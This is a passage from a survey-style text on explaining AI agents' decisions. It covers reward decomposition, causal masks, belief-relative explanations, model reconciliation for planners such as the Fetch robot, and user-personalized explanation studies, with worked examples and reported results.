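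Many students also asked why one option was better than another they preferred, so Khan, Poupart and Black had the program fill in the same templates for both. The explanations still can't justify the model behind the recommendation. *Automated Explanations for MDP Policies* acknowledges that the method relies only on the given probabilities and rewards, and leaves extending it to reinforcement learning for future work.

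### Weighing one action against another

Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, made that extension for agents that learn Q-values. An ordinary Q-value is a single number, so it doesn't reveal whether a racing agent swerved to get closer to the finish or to avoid a crash. Reward decomposition splits the reward into named types before training, and the agent learns a separate Q-value for each type c. These add up to the usual one:

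Q(s, a) = Σ Q_c(s, a)

To explain why the agent prefers action a₁ to a₂, the program subtracts the values type by type:

Δ_c = Q_c(s, a₁) − Q_c(s, a₂)

A positive difference is a reason for the agent's choice, and a negative one is a reason against it. Juozapaitis and colleagues call the full list of differences a reward difference explanation. This list can be long. For example, the reward for an agent that plays the video game Dota 2 has more than ten types. *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples* (2026) notes that earlier research found that direct displays of numerical rewards and costs were overwhelming when the policy was complex.

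Suppose the designers of the StarCraft agent had split its reward into four types, and someone asks why it built a depot instead of barracks. The values are invented:

| Reward type | Depot | Barracks | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enemy units destroyed | 30 | 23 | +7 |
| Enemy buildings destroyed | 21 | 16 | +5 |
| Construction costs | −4 | −6 | +2 |
| Own units lost | −17 | −9 | −8 |
| Total | 30 | 24 | +6 |

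The program adds up the disadvantages of the depot, which gives d = 8. It then finds the smallest set of advantages whose sum is greater than d by adding them from largest to smallest. Destroyed units alone give 7, which is not enough, but destroyed units and buildings together give 7 + 5 = 12. Juozapaitis and colleagues call this set MSX⁺.

To show why the explanation needs both advantages, the program removes the smaller one, which leaves v = 12 − 5 = 7, and finds the smallest set of disadvantages that adds up to more than v. This set, called MSX⁻, contains only the loss of more of the agent's own units, at 8. The whole explanation is "a depot should lead to more destroyed enemy units and buildings, which together outweigh the loss of more of the agent's own units". It leaves out construction costs, although they also favor the depot, because the other two advantages are enough to justify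 the choice.

If an action is better on every count, it has no disadvantages to outweigh. Juozapaitis and colleagues say that both sets are then empty, although their formula strictly requires a sum greater than zero, and so at least one advantage. A program could state here that the action is better in every respect.

They expect their explanations to be shorter than those of Khan and colleagues, who assume the worst about every omitted reason. Juozapaitis and colleagues instead use the disadvantages the agent actually predicted, and show them. (They also write that the 2009 method doesn't use reward decomposition, but its version for large problems does add up separate reward variables.)

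Taking the largest advantages first always finds the smallest set because the reasons add up. That isn't true of other kinds of sufficient explanation. *Procedure without Judgment* (2026) calls a set of input features sufficient if the decision stays the same whenever those features keep their values, whatever values the others take. One decision can have several such sets of different sizes, even when no feature can be removed from any of them. Suppose an agent attacks if it has at least 20 army units, or if it knows the enemy's location and the enemy has no army. When all three facts hold, the size of the agent's army is a sufficient reason by itself, and the other two facts are a sufficient reason together. *Unifying Formal Explanations* (2026) reports that finding the smallest set is NP-hard even for decision trees, which means that no known algorithm does it efficiently in every case.

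### Values that match what the agent will do

The sums justify an action only if the Q-values for the separate types are right. An earlier method, the hybrid reward architecture (HRA), trains each of them as if the agent would pursue only that type of reward from then on. Juozapaitis and colleagues show how this fails in CliffWorld, a small grid with cliffs, gold, a monster and treasure. In the cell directly below the treasure, the HRA agent keeps walking into a wall. Its value for gold is calculated as if it will go back for the gold, and its value for treasure as if it will take the treasure. Walking into the wall therefore seems to keep both rewards available, whereas stepping up to the treasure ends the game without the gold. An explanation based on these values would wrongly show that walking into the wall is the best action.

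Their own algorithm, drQ, first finds the action a⁺ with the highest total value in the next state s′. It then adjusts the value of every type toward

r_c + γQ_c(s′, a⁺)

so all the types assume the same future behavior. Juozapaitis and colleagues prove that these values converge to the correct ones when the agent stores them in a table. The proof doesn't cover neural networks, although a version trained by gradient descent came very close to the true values in CliffWorld.

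The explanations also exposed problems in training. Near the landing pad in LunarLander, the reasons that justified firing the main engine were speed and distance to the pad. Both come from shaping rewards, which designers add to guide learning. The penalty for crashing hardly mattered. In the HRA agent, some penalties had large positive Q-values, which Juozapaitis and colleagues traced to the optimizer. They presented these case studies for developers and left tests with non-experts to separate work. *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents* extends the approach to actor-critic agents, which learn a policy alongside the value estimates, to help designers find out why training fails.

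### Linking each reward to what the agent sees

Reward decomposition doesn't show which parts of a situation produced the values. Lu, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Causal State Distillation for Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, try to add this for agents that play video games from the screen. For every reward type i, a neural network learns a mask that hides part of the screen and leaves a part αᵢ visible. Training pushes the masks toward the following properties:

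- Sufficiency: the visible parts and the action should predict the reward r, so training minimizes ‖Σ R(αᵢ, a) − r‖, where R is the predicted reward.
- Sparseness: each mask should hide as much as possible, so training maximizes H(s | αᵢ), the uncertainty about the full screen s that remains after seeing αᵢ.
- Independence: masks for different rewards should show different things, so training minimizes I(αᵢ; αⱼ), the information that two visible parts share.

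Training also discourages the masks from relying on things that can't cause a reward, such as the scoreboard. Without masks, a standard method for highlighting important pixels identified the scoreboard as the basis for a Q-value, which reverses cause and effect.

Lu and colleagues illustrate the method with Gopher, in which a farmer earns 0.8 for hitting a gopher and 0.15 for filling a hole. In one situation, the agent moves left instead of moving left and striking. Moving left has a higher Q-value for the gopher reward (0.882 versus 0.486, a difference of +0.396) but a lower one for the ground reward (0.683 versus 0.730, a difference of −0.047). The gopher reward is enough to justify the move because its advantage outweighs the ground reward's disadvantage. The masks show that the gopher reward depends on the gopher and the farmer, and Lu and colleagues infer that the agent is getting into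 position to hit the gopher as it emerges. They acknowledge that some of their conclusions rest on their own reading of the masks, and they leave a user study for later.

R-Mask, the version that produced this example, still lets the agent choose its actions from the full screen, so a mask can be enough to predict the reward without showing everything the choice depended on. Given only the visible parts, the agent made the same choice 84.6% of the time in Gopher but only 65.8% in MsPacman. Without training for sparseness and independence, the MsPacman figure rose to 88.2%, but those masks left about 93% of the screen visible, so they explained very little.

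In another version, Q-Mask, the agent sees only the unmasked parts when it acts. This worked better in a small grid world where the researchers knew the correct masks, but it produced less distinct masks and lower scores in the two video games.

MsPacman also has rewards that depend on one another. Eating an energy pill turns the ghosts blue, and only then can Pacman eat them for a much larger reward. The masks for pills and ghosts often looked alike, which Lu and colleagues attribute to the dependence between the rewards. Training them to be independent conflicts with the fact that eating a pill is a step toward eating a ghost, a relationship that a causal chain would describe.

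### A justification and a causal account

According to *Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, the reward differences used by Juozapaitis and colleagues show which action has an "advantage" over another. The minimally complete explanation can't show this in StarCraft, where every action has the same goal. In the four-type example, the program can show how much more the agent expects to destroy with a depot than with barracks, and also that the agent expects to lose more units, a drawback that the minimally complete explanation can't include.

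The sufficiency test uses the agent's own values, so it avoids the risk that a surrogate policy gives reasons the agent didn't have. But it guarantees only that these values favor the action, which can still be a bad one, as when the HRA agent's values favored walking into a wall.

The test also omits how the action produces the reward. "A depot should lead to more destroyed units and buildings" is a proven advantage according to the agent's values, but it doesn't mention the army, which links the depot to the destruction. Adding more reward types wouldn't help, because the army isn't a reward. The causal chain includes that link but doesn't show that the action is better than the alternative.

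The explanations from both methods depend on how finely the designers divide the categories. Suppose they split "enemy units destroyed" into seven kinds of unit, each with a difference of +1, instead of a single difference of +7. The largest advantages are then buildings (5) and construction costs (2), and the program must add two kinds of unit to exceed 8. The explanation grows from two advantages to four and now includes construction costs, although the agent and its decision are the same.

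A program could combine the two approaches by using the sufficiency test to decide which rewards to mention, then using the causal graph to find the steps that lead to them. This would help most when an action leads to many rewards, since the 2020 definition doesn't rank them. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* lists six works that combine reward decomposition with other methods, including explanations of an agent's whole policy.

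### When each method is usable

Khan's method needs a known model of the environment and an optimal policy. This suits planning problems like course advising, where the program took about a second per explanation despite 117.4 million possible states. The method of Juozapaitis and colleagues works without such a model, but the agent has to learn separate values during training, so the method can't explain an already trained agent that learned only total values. The action influence model needs only a graph and recorded experience, and it leaves the agent unchanged.

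The reward must also have meaningful parts. *A Closer Look at Reward Decomposition for High-Level Robotic Explanations* (2023) points out that most robotic tasks reward only success or failure. If the coffee robot earns a reward only when the user has coffee, there is one reward type, so the only available reason for an action is that it makes success more likely. The causal chain would still distinguish buying coffee from fetching an umbrella. The 2023 paper avoids this problem by giving separate rewards for properties of objects, such as shape and color, which changes the task the robot learns.

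Researchers continue to use these explanations. *Explainable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Extended Reality Codec Adaptation* (2024) applies reward decomposition to cooperating agents, and the survey *Explainable AI for Next-Generation Wireless Physical Layer* (2026) presents reward differences and minimal sufficient explanations as ways to compare two actions. *TalkToAgent* (2025) reduces the manual work by using a language model to read the code of the reward function, identify its parts and rewrite it to return each part separately. It can also split a Q-value over time to show when the agent expects each reward. This shows some of the order of events, which a plain sum leaves out, but it doesn't show what connects them.

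Automation is harder when the reward isn't written as readable code. Developers train many language models with a reward model, a neural network that learns from people's judgments to give each answer a single score. *Explainable reinforcement learning from human feedback to improve alignment* (2025) explains a high score by finding the training examples that contributed to it, but it doesn't provide named advantages and disadvantages to weigh.

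*Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (Eldagla, Rane and colleagues, 2026) splits a learned reward model into values that people share and values specific to each user. The method recovered differences planted in artificial data, but on two real datasets the user-specific parts did not reliably improve predictions over the shared part. Learned parts can add up to the total even if some of them are not reasons worth giving, so somebody has to check the parts before a program uses them to justify an action.

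## Fitting the explanation to an explainee whose knowledge is known

The programs of Khan, Juozapaitis, Madumal and their colleagues give the same answer to everyone who asks the same question. A program with a model of the explainee's beliefs can give a better explanation, because it can leave out what they already know and correct their mistakes.

### Explanation relative to beliefs

Halpern and Pearl (2008), in *Causes and Explanations*, set out a definition, already in print by 2005, on which every explanation is relative to the explainee's beliefs. They represent those beliefs as a set K of situations that the explainee considers possible. The fact X = x explains an event relative to K under four conditions:

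1. The event happens in every situation in K, so the explainee accepts that it happened.
2. In every situation in K where X = x holds, it is enough to cause the event.
3. X contains nothing that the second condition could do without.
4. X = x is true in some situations in K and false in others, so the explainee neither knows it already nor rules it out.

An explainee may also be unsure how the world works. The explanation then has two parts, (ψ, X = x), where ψ is causal information such as "depots allow a larger army".

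In a simplified version of the chain from depots to destroyed enemy buildings, the army grows if the agent builds a depot or if an ally sends troops, and a larger army always destroys buildings. Two people ask why the enemy lost its buildings. An experienced player who missed the middle of the game thinks there was a depot, or allied troops, or both. "The agent built a depot" meets all four conditions for this player. "The agent had a larger army" fails the fourth, because the player can already infer it from the destruction. The other person is a newcomer who saw the agent build the depot but doesn't know what depots do. The newcomer, unlike the player, needs to be told that depots allow a larger army.

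A strict reading of the fourth condition excludes the newcomer's explanation, because the condition requires doubt about the fact itself and the newcomer saw the depot. But Halpern and Pearl clearly want to allow such cases. In their opening example, someone who knows that Mr. Johansson worked with asbestos needs to be told how asbestos causes lung cancer, not where he worked.

The explainee's beliefs also affect how many causes an explanation needs. *Causality Without Causal Models* (2025) describes a bottle that shatters after two people throw rocks. The explanation has to mention both throws under one set of beliefs, but either throw is enough under another.

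Halpern and Pearl also allow partial explanations. If Victoria has a tan, "she went to the Canary Islands" explains it only if it was sunny there. If the explainee gives that a probability of 0.9, the explanation has a "goodness" of 0.9, and adding "and it was sunny" raises it to 1. A program could use this measure to decide whether to include another link. It would need a second measure to avoid trivial answers, because "there was oxygen" can be a very good partial explanation of a forest fire even though it hardly makes a fire more likely. Halpern and Pearl offer one, called explanatory power, but give no rule for weighing it against goodness.

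The definition narrows down possibilities, which helps people who are unsure but not people who are mistaken. If the newcomer is convinced that depots only store supplies, no situation in K contains the true rule, so narrowing K can't lead to it. *Towards the Role of Theory of Mind in Explanation* (2020) points out that Halpern and Pearl don't discuss discrepancies between the explainer and the explainee. *A Communication-First Account of Explanation* (2025) adds a speaker to Halpern and Pearl's model, which has only a listener.

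### Correcting the explainee's model

Model reconciliation starts from the differences between the agent's model of a task and the person's. Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2017) developed it in *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* for automated planning, where an agent calculates a plan from an explicit model instead of learning by trial and error. The model lists the starting state, the goal, and the cost, preconditions and effects of every action. The agent has a model Mᴿ, and the person watching has their own version, Mᴴ. The agent's plan π* has the lowest total cost in Mᴿ. If it also has the lowest total cost in Mᴴ, the person would have chosen it too and there is nothing to explain. If it doesn't, the agent can either switch to a plan the person expects or correct the person's model.

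To compare the models, the program breaks each one into simple statements, such as "moving requires a tucked arm". An explanation is a set of corrections, each of which adds one missing statement to the person's model or removes one false statement. Every correction has to agree with the agent's model. The explanation is complete if, in the corrected model M̂,

C(π*, M̂) = C*(M̂)

where the left side is the cost of the agent's plan and the right side is the cost of the cheapest plan. In other words, the person can no longer think of a better plan.

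Chakraborti and colleagues define four kinds of explanation:

- A model patch explanation lists every difference between the two models. It is always complete, but it can be very long.
- A plan patch explanation lists only the differences that concern actions in the plan. It can include irrelevant differences and still be incomplete, because the person may prefer another plan on the basis of a mistake about some other action.
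- A minimally complete explanation, or MCE, is the smallest set of corrections that makes the plan optimal.
- A minimally monotonic explanation is the smallest set of corrections after which the plan stays optimal, whichever of the remaining differences the person learns about later.

### The Fetch robot

The example is Fetch, a wheeled robot with one arm, which has to carry a block from one place to another. It can topple if it drives with its arm out and its torso raised. Its plan is to pick up the block, tuck its arm, move, and put the block down. The person expects the same plan without the arm being tucked. The person's model lacks three statements: moving requires a tucked arm, moving requires a lowered torso, and tucking the arm also lowers the torso. The person does know about a separate "crouch" action, which lowers the torso without tucking the arm.

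With only three differences, it is possible to check every combination. The table counts each action as one unit of cost.

| What the person learns | Cheapest way to get the block there, after picking it up | Is the robot's plan optimal? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Move | No |
| Moving requires a tucked arm | Tuck, move | Yes |
| Moving requires a lowered torso | Crouch, move | No |
| Tucking lowers the torso | Move | No |
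| Moving requires a tucked arm and a lowered torso | Tuck, crouch, move | No |
| Moving requires a tucked arm; tucking lowers the torso | Tuck, move | Yes |
| Moving requires a lowered torso; tucking lowers the torso | Tuck, move (or crouch, move) | Yes |
| All three | Tuck, move | Yes |

The MCE is the single correction "moving requires a tucked arm". This explanation can stop working when the person learns another true fact. Suppose they find out that moving also requires a lowered torso. They still don't know that tucking lowers it, so they think the robot has to tuck and then crouch, and its plan seems to leave out a step.

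Chakraborti and colleagues avoid this problem with a longer explanation, that moving requires a lowered torso and tucking lowers the torso. The plan then stays optimal even if the person also learns about the arm. But crouching would be equally good under this explanation, so the person still doesn't know why the robot tucked its arm, and could direct it to move with its arm out. The pair "moving requires a tucked arm" and "tucking lowers the torso" is just as short, also keeps the plan optimal as the person learns more, and explains why the robot tucked its arm. Both pairs meet the definition of a minimally monotonic explanation, which provides no basis for choosing the better one.

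People valued theoretically equivalent corrections differently in a study cited in *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable Automated Planning & Decision Making* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati, 2020).

An MCE is reasonable for a single encounter. It is riskier when someone works with an agent for months, because they will learn more about the agent, and an MCE for one plan can undo the explanation of an earlier one.

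### Two definitions with one name

An MCE in model reconciliation differs from the minimally complete explanation that Madumal and colleagues defined in 2020, despite the shared name. An MCE is the smallest set of corrections to a person's model that makes a whole plan optimal in it, and "complete" means that no better plan remains in that model. The 2020 definition shortens the causal chain of a single action, and uses "complete" to mean listing the whole chain.

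The two can therefore give very different explanations. A StarCraft player who shares the agent's model would receive an empty MCE, but an explanation under the 2020 definition would still cover depots, the army and the destroyed enemy. For a viewer who expected barracks before any depot, the MCE could be "barracks require a depot". This is a precondition, which the 2020 definition can't include.

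A method described in the 2020 survey by Chakraborti and colleagues is closer to the work on causal chains. It runs model reconciliation with an empty human model to find the smallest set of causal links that justifies every action in the plan. Like the 2020 definition, it assumes that the explainee knows nothing, but it selects links because they are needed to justify the plan rather than by their position in a chain.

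### Searching for the corrections

To find an MCE, the program first calculates the optimal plan in the person's uncorrected model and compares it with the agent's plan. If the agent's plan is worse or can't be carried out in that model, the program tries each possible correction separately, then pairs, then sets of three, and so on. The first set that makes the agent's plan optimal is the smallest that can, because the program has already tried all the smaller ones. To save time, it starts with corrections to actions in the agent's plan or in the plan the person would currently prefer, because other corrections can't change which of those two plans is better.

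To find a minimally monotonic explanation, the program starts with the agent's model and removes corrections. It searches for the largest set it can remove while the plan stays optimal at every point, and the corrections that remain are the explanation. If removing one set makes the plan suboptimal, the program doesn't need to test any larger set that contains it. Ten differences give 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible models, but in four block-stacking problems the program examined only 32 to 128 of them.

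Chakraborti and colleagues tested the searches on standard planning problems and created the human models by deleting random preconditions and effects from the agent's model. The sizes below are ranges over four problems of each type.

| Type of problem | All differences | MCE | Minimally monotonic explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stacking blocks | 10 | 2–3 | 3–5 |
| Planetary rover | 10 | 1–2 | 1–2 |
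| Logistics | 5 | 4–5 | 4–5 |

How much an MCE can omit depends on the task. In logistics, nearly every difference affected the plan, so there was little to leave out.

The search also slows down as the number of differences between the models grows. For one block-stacking problem, it took 18 seconds with three differences and nearly two hours with ten. A faster version replaces the full check for optimality with simpler tests, such as whether every action in the plan contributes something that a later step needs. In two of the logistics problems, this version returned incomplete explanations, with three corrections instead of the five needed.

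### The 2018 study with people

A follow-up paper with the same main title, *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2018), tested the approach in a mock rescue mission. A robot inside a damaged building has an up-to-date map, while its human commander outside has the map from before the disaster. From the corrections, the commander learns where rubble blocks a path or where a path is clear.

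In the first experiment, 22 participants played the robot and explained 12 plans by marking corrections on the commander's map. Twelve participants had to show that each plan was correct and optimal, and they most often listed all the differences. The other ten also had to use as little information as possible, and most of their explanations were MCEs. The researchers suggest that the full lists were popular because they were fairly short and nobody was under time pressure.

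Some participants left out even more than an MCE allows when they treated the plan as something the robot had already done. A commander who sees the robot drive through a corridor can work out that there is no rubble in it. People often ask about a reinforcement learning agent's actions just after watching them, so the explanation can leave out whatever they learned by watching, which an explanation of a future plan would have to include.

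In the second experiment, 27 participants played the commander and judged whether each of 12 plans was optimal or merely workable. They gained 50 points for a correct answer, lost 20 for a wrong one, and lost 5 for requesting an explanation. They could also pass without penalty. When the robot followed its own optimal plan, participants who requested an explanation received an MCE, a plan patch or a full model patch at random.

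The researchers report that participants who asked for explanations overwhelmingly made the right choice, including on maps where the plan patch proved only that the plan would work, not that it was the best. Most participants also found the explanations helpful and easy to understand. But the paper doesn't test statistically whether one type of explanation worked better than another. The experiment therefore shows that people can use an MCE but doesn't show that it is better for them than the full list. The differences were also all on a map, where a correction is probably easier to take in than a new rule about how an action works.

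The experiment also measured how much plan cost rises when the robot avoids explanations. The robot's own best plans cost 5.5 on average and needed 2.5 corrections. Plans that matched the commander's expectations needed no corrections but cost 16, almost three times as much. Plans in between cost 8.5 and needed one correction.

### Reinforcement learning agents

This method is hard to apply to a reinforcement learning agent for two reasons. A model-free agent has no list of preconditions and effects to compare with the person's. Its policy may also not be optimal. If the agent makes a mistake, such as walking into a wall, even a full list of differences won't make that action the best one, so no complete explanation exists.

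Finkelstein, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Model Transforms*, avoid both problems by changing the agent's environment until the agent does what the observer expected. The change that achieves this indicates what the observer didn't know.

In their example, a taxi has to collect a passenger but first drives somewhere else. The observer expected it to go straight to the passenger. The program makes a copy of the environment in which taxis can drive through walls and trains the agent again. The new agent still takes the detour, so walls aren't the reason. The program then removes the need for fuel and retrains the agent, which now drives straight to the passenger. The explanation is that the taxi needs fuel and was on its way to the gas station.

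The program looks for the fewest changes that make the retrained agent take the expected action in every state where the observer had an expectation. It needs only those expectations and a list of changes to try, not the observer's model. It also doesn't require an optimal policy, because it compares two policies from the same learning algorithm.

Retraining takes a lot of computation. In the experiments, each agent trained for at least 600,000 episodes, and the basic search trains a new agent for every combination of changes it tries. A faster version starts from the existing policy and tests groups of changes together. For example, if removing all the walls has no effect, the search doesn't test the walls one by one. Finkelstein and colleagues tried the methods in 12 environments, with at most three changes per explanation. In one environment, the basic search took more than seven times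 as long as the faster version. The faster version's explanations accounted for less of the expected behavior, but still 84% of it in the single-agent environment where it did worst.

The study had no human participants. The researchers simulated an observer who lacked some information, such as the need for fuel, and who expected the best behavior given the rest. A real observer could expect the same behavior for another reason. Someone who knows that taxis need fuel but thinks this one has a full tank would also expect it to go straight to the passenger. The program would tell them that taxis need fuel, which they already know, and not that the tank is low. It is easier to find out what behavior an observer expects than to find out their whole model, but the expected behavior doesn't always reveal which belief is wrong.

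The observer also has to be able to understand the changes. "The taxi no longer needs fuel" is understandable, but a change to one of a neural network's inputs might not be. Somebody still has to describe the environment in readable variables, as Madumal and colleagues did when they drew their causal graphs by hand.

### Chance and doubt

An observer can also overlook that actions in many environments have uncertain results. One change that Finkelstein and colleagues use removes every outcome of an action except the most likely one. On a frozen lake, for instance, an agent that might slip could take a long route around a hole. If it takes the short route once it can no longer slip, the observer probably hadn't allowed for slipping.

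The program may also be uncertain about the observer. *On Generating Monolithic and Model Reconciling Explanations in Probabilistic Scenarios* (Vasileiou, Yeoh and colleagues, 2024) represents what the agent and the observer believe as logical statements. An explanation consists of statements for the observer to add and statements to give up. For example, suppose an observer knows that a depot lets the agent build barracks but thinks the agent has no depot. To explain how the agent could build barracks, the program adds "the agent has a depot" and withdraws "the agent has no depot".

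When it is uncertain what the person believes, the program gives each statement a weight. Other things being equal, a situation in which a statement with weight w is true is eʷ times as probable as one in which it is false. If "the agent has no depot" is the only statement and has a weight of 2, its probability is e²/(1 + e²) ≈ 0.88. The program then searches for an explanation that makes the fact in question more probable to the person while conflicting as little as possible with what they probably believe. This version still treats the agent's own knowledge as certain. Vasileiou and colleagues evaluated it on computational benchmarks.

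### Two strong assumptions

The 2017 method assumes that the human reasons as well as the planner. An explanation is complete if the agent's plan is optimal in the corrected model, but a person will be convinced only if they can see that it is. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* concedes that people aren't perfectly rational but maintains that the explanations are still useful in many situations. The 2018 study contains evidence against the assumption. Participants asked for an explanation about a third of the time even when the plan was already optimal on their own map, and no explanation was available because there was nothing to correct. This figure comes from only 40 cases, and the researchers attribute it partly to the scoring, which encouraged caution. But comparing routes on a small map is much easier than comparing strategies in StarCraft.

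People who can't work out the consequences of a correction need help with the reasoning, which the 2020 survey by Chakraborti and colleagues calls inference reconciliation. A program can show them how their own plan would fail or be worse than the program's, or explain the task using a simplified model. Either would add material that an MCE leaves out, so the shortest set of corrections may be too short for them.

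The method also assumes that the program has the human's model. Chakraborti and colleagues state this assumption and expect that a real system would have to learn the model. In their tests they knew it because they had made it themselves, and in the 2018 study because they had given participants the map. If the program has the model wrong, the explanation can leave out something the human needs or include something they already know. For example, if the program's model of a newcomer wrongly includes knowledge of what depots do, the program will leave out the link between depots and the army, and the explanation will still pass the program's own check for completeness.

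## Finding out what the explainee needs when it is not known

A program that explains an agent usually has no model of the person asking. The question "why?" could come from a newcomer, an experienced player or the engineer who built the agent. But people reveal what they know through the plans they suggest, the actions that surprise them and the questions they ask next. The program can use this to adjust its explanation.

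### Estimating expertise from a question

In *Hierarchical Expertise-Level Modeling for User Specific Robot-Behavior Explanations*, Sreedharan, Srivastava and Kambhampati (2018) estimate a person's expertise from the foil. Their program has an explicit planning model of the task, and they assume that the person understands a simplified version of this model, with some facts missing but none wrong.

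In their example, a rover on Mars has to sample a rock. It first drives to its base to recharge, because taking a sample requires a battery level above 75%. An operator asks why it didn't drive straight to the rock. The program has a list of facts that operators might not know, such as the battery thresholds and the limit on storage, and treats every combination of known and missing facts as a possible operator. It then does the following:

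1. It rules out every combination in which driving straight to the rock would fail, because an operator who knew those facts wouldn't have suggested it.
2. From the combinations that remain, it picks those with the fewest known facts.
3. It finds the smallest set of additional facts that makes the suggested plan fail even for these least informed operators.

Here the explanation is the 75% threshold. It also works for operators who know more, because in this framework additional facts can only rule plans out. The operator can't have known the threshold already, or they would have seen that the direct route fails. The program therefore doesn't have to determine exactly how much the operator knows.

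In 30 rover problems, refuting a single foil took 3.6 changes to the person's model on average. Explaining every fact on the program's list would have taken about 169. These were computational tests without participants.

The foil also indicates how much detail to give. In a demonstration, a robot puts away groceries but leaves a person to put the sugar jar on a high shelf. When a naive user asks why the robot doesn't finish the job, the explanation is that it can't reach the shelf. When an expert suggests a particular way to grip the jar, the explanation is that gripping it low down would make the robot collide with the table. *Using state abstractions to compute personalized contrastive explanations for AI agent behavior* (Sreedharan, Srivastava and Kambhampati, 2021) extends the method to people with false beliefs. In its version of the rover example, an engineer asks why the rover didn't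 charge from its solar cells on the way. The engineer evidently knows that sampling takes energy, so the program can leave that out.

A model-free agent has no list of preconditions to search, but its explainer could use a cruder form of the same idea by treating the variables named in a question as familiar and focusing on the links between them. For example, a viewer who asks "why spend income on a worker?" presumably knows that workers cost money but may not know that they bring it in.

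Repeating the threshold won't help an operator who knows it but hasn't noticed that it rules out the direct route. *Explain it as simple as possible, but no simpler* (Sreedharan, Srivastava and Kambhampati, 2025) addresses this by simplifying the problem. In the paper's example, a robot chef says it can't bake a cake, and its owner asks why. The robot's full model includes arm movements and the chance that things slip. The program removes such details as long as baking the cake remains impossible, until it has a small model in which mixing batter requires a whisk. It then goes through an imaginary attempt that fails at the mixing step because there is no whisk.

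This program chooses the level of detail based on what the question requires and a rough measure of how hard the model is to reason about, so it doesn't need to guess who is asking. *Fanoos* (2020), an interactive system for explaining learned systems, instead adjusts the level in response to the user, without anyone having to label which terms are more abstract than others.

### Learning the types of user

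*Not all users are the same* (Soni, Sreedharan and Kambhampati, 2021) assumes that users fall into a few types, and that users of the same type have similar beliefs. The program doesn't know the types in advance, so it learns them from observers who are given various facts about the task, then watch a robot and label each step as expected or unexpected. For each observer, the program estimates the smallest set of facts that would make every step expected. It then groups observers who need similar sets, and checks the groups by counting how often two members who received the same facts label the same step differently. It stops adding groups when doing so no longer reduces these disagreements by much.

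When a new user arrives, the program starts with a probability for each type and updates it after every label. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of all StarCraft viewers are newcomers. A newcomer finds an unexplained supply depot unexpected with probability 0.8, and an experienced player with probability 0.1. If a viewer labels the depot as unexpected, the probability that they are a newcomer rises to

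(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.1) ≈ 0.89

The program compares the penalty for giving a fact with the penalty for leaving a step unexplained. It may therefore withhold an explanation at first, briefly confusing the user, to learn the user's type from their reaction.

Soni and colleagues tested this on a simulated rescue robot with five types of supervisor, each with different false beliefs. One type, for example, thinks that refueling is unnecessary and that puddles can break the robot. Each message and each unexplained step added one point to a penalty. A program that knew the supervisor's type had an average penalty of 1.73. The average was 0.93 higher when the program had to infer the type, and 12.06 higher when it treated all supervisors as a single type.

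They then ran a study with 40 people, assigning each a type and teaching them its beliefs. Half received personalized explanations, and the other half received explanations designed to make the robot's behavior understandable to all five types at once.

| Average per participant | For all types | Personalized | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time with the robot (seconds) | 120 | 101 | 0.04 |
| Steps still unexpected at the end | 1.45 | 0.65 | 0.032 |
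| Quiz score (out of 4) | 2.6 | 3.45 | 0.024 |

The quiz covered the facts that the participant's own type needed. The explanations for all types should also have included these facts, but participants remembered fewer of them from those explanations. This suggests that surplus information in an explanation of an agent does harm. However, the personalized program also responded to participants' labels, which may account for part of its advantage.

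The setup favored the method. Every participant belonged to one of the types the program had learned, while a real viewer may fit none of them. The program learned the types from simulated observers, with about 1,000 labels from each. Each time the robot acted, participants also had to review the labels of all the steps so far, which few people would do voluntarily.

If the program picks the wrong type, an unexpected label can correct it. But the labels only show surprise, and people can misunderstand an action that doesn't surprise them. A newcomer who thinks that workers fight will find it natural for the agent to train one. The program would count this as a sign of experience and explain even less. It seems safer to start with a low estimate of what someone knows, because a high one can leave a false belief in place, while a low one wastes some of their time.

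### Spreading the explanation over the task

A person can also receive the right facts at the wrong time. *Online Explanation Generation for Planning Tasks in Human-Robot Teaming* (Zakershahrak, Gong and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a voice assistant helping Mark get ready for work. When it suggests instant coffee, it tells him he has run out of beans. When it suggests a light breakfast, it mentions his early meeting, and when he needs to call a taxi, it tells him his car has broken down. It does not announce all of this when he wakes up.

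Their method builds on model reconciliation, so it corrects the person's model of the task. The program compares the robot's plan with the plan the person expects and finds the first step where they differ. Just before that step, it gives the corrections needed to make the two plans agree that far. It then recalculates what the person expects and moves on to the next difference. The method has three versions:

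- The whole plan so far has to match what the person expects, and later corrections must not make earlier steps puzzling again.
- Only the next action has to match, on the assumption that a busy person won't reconsider earlier ones.
- The plan so far has to match any one of the plans that the person would consider equally good.

Zakershahrak and colleagues tested these with people supervising a simulated Mars rover. The participants' introduction to the task left out some facts, such as the rover's limited storage and the need to calibrate its camera. Participants judged whether each of 30 actions was questionable while also solving spatial puzzles. Only the two actions that the researchers had inserted at random were questionable. The comparison groups received a minimal set of corrections (an MCE), either all at once or split at random over the task.

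| Explanation | Corrections in total | Accuracy | Actions questioned |
|---|---|---|---|
| All at once | 5 | 80.4% | 7.3 |
| Split at random | 5 | 74.6% | 8.8 |
| Staged, whole plan so far | 6 | 85.8% | 5.3 |
| Staged, next action only | 5 | 85.2% | 5.3 |
| Staged, any equally good plan | 3 | 87.2% | 4.9 |

Participants made significantly better judgments with the staged explanations than with the other two, and reported a lower workload. Splitting the explanation at random was significantly worse than giving it all at once, so the benefit came from the timing and not just from smaller portions. The three staged versions didn't differ significantly from one another, although one gave twice as many corrections as another. Zakershahrak and colleagues suggest that the size of each portion mattered most.

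These results come from 94 of the 150 people recruited. The researchers excluded anyone who failed to identify the two inserted actions, so the results may not apply to less attentive viewers.

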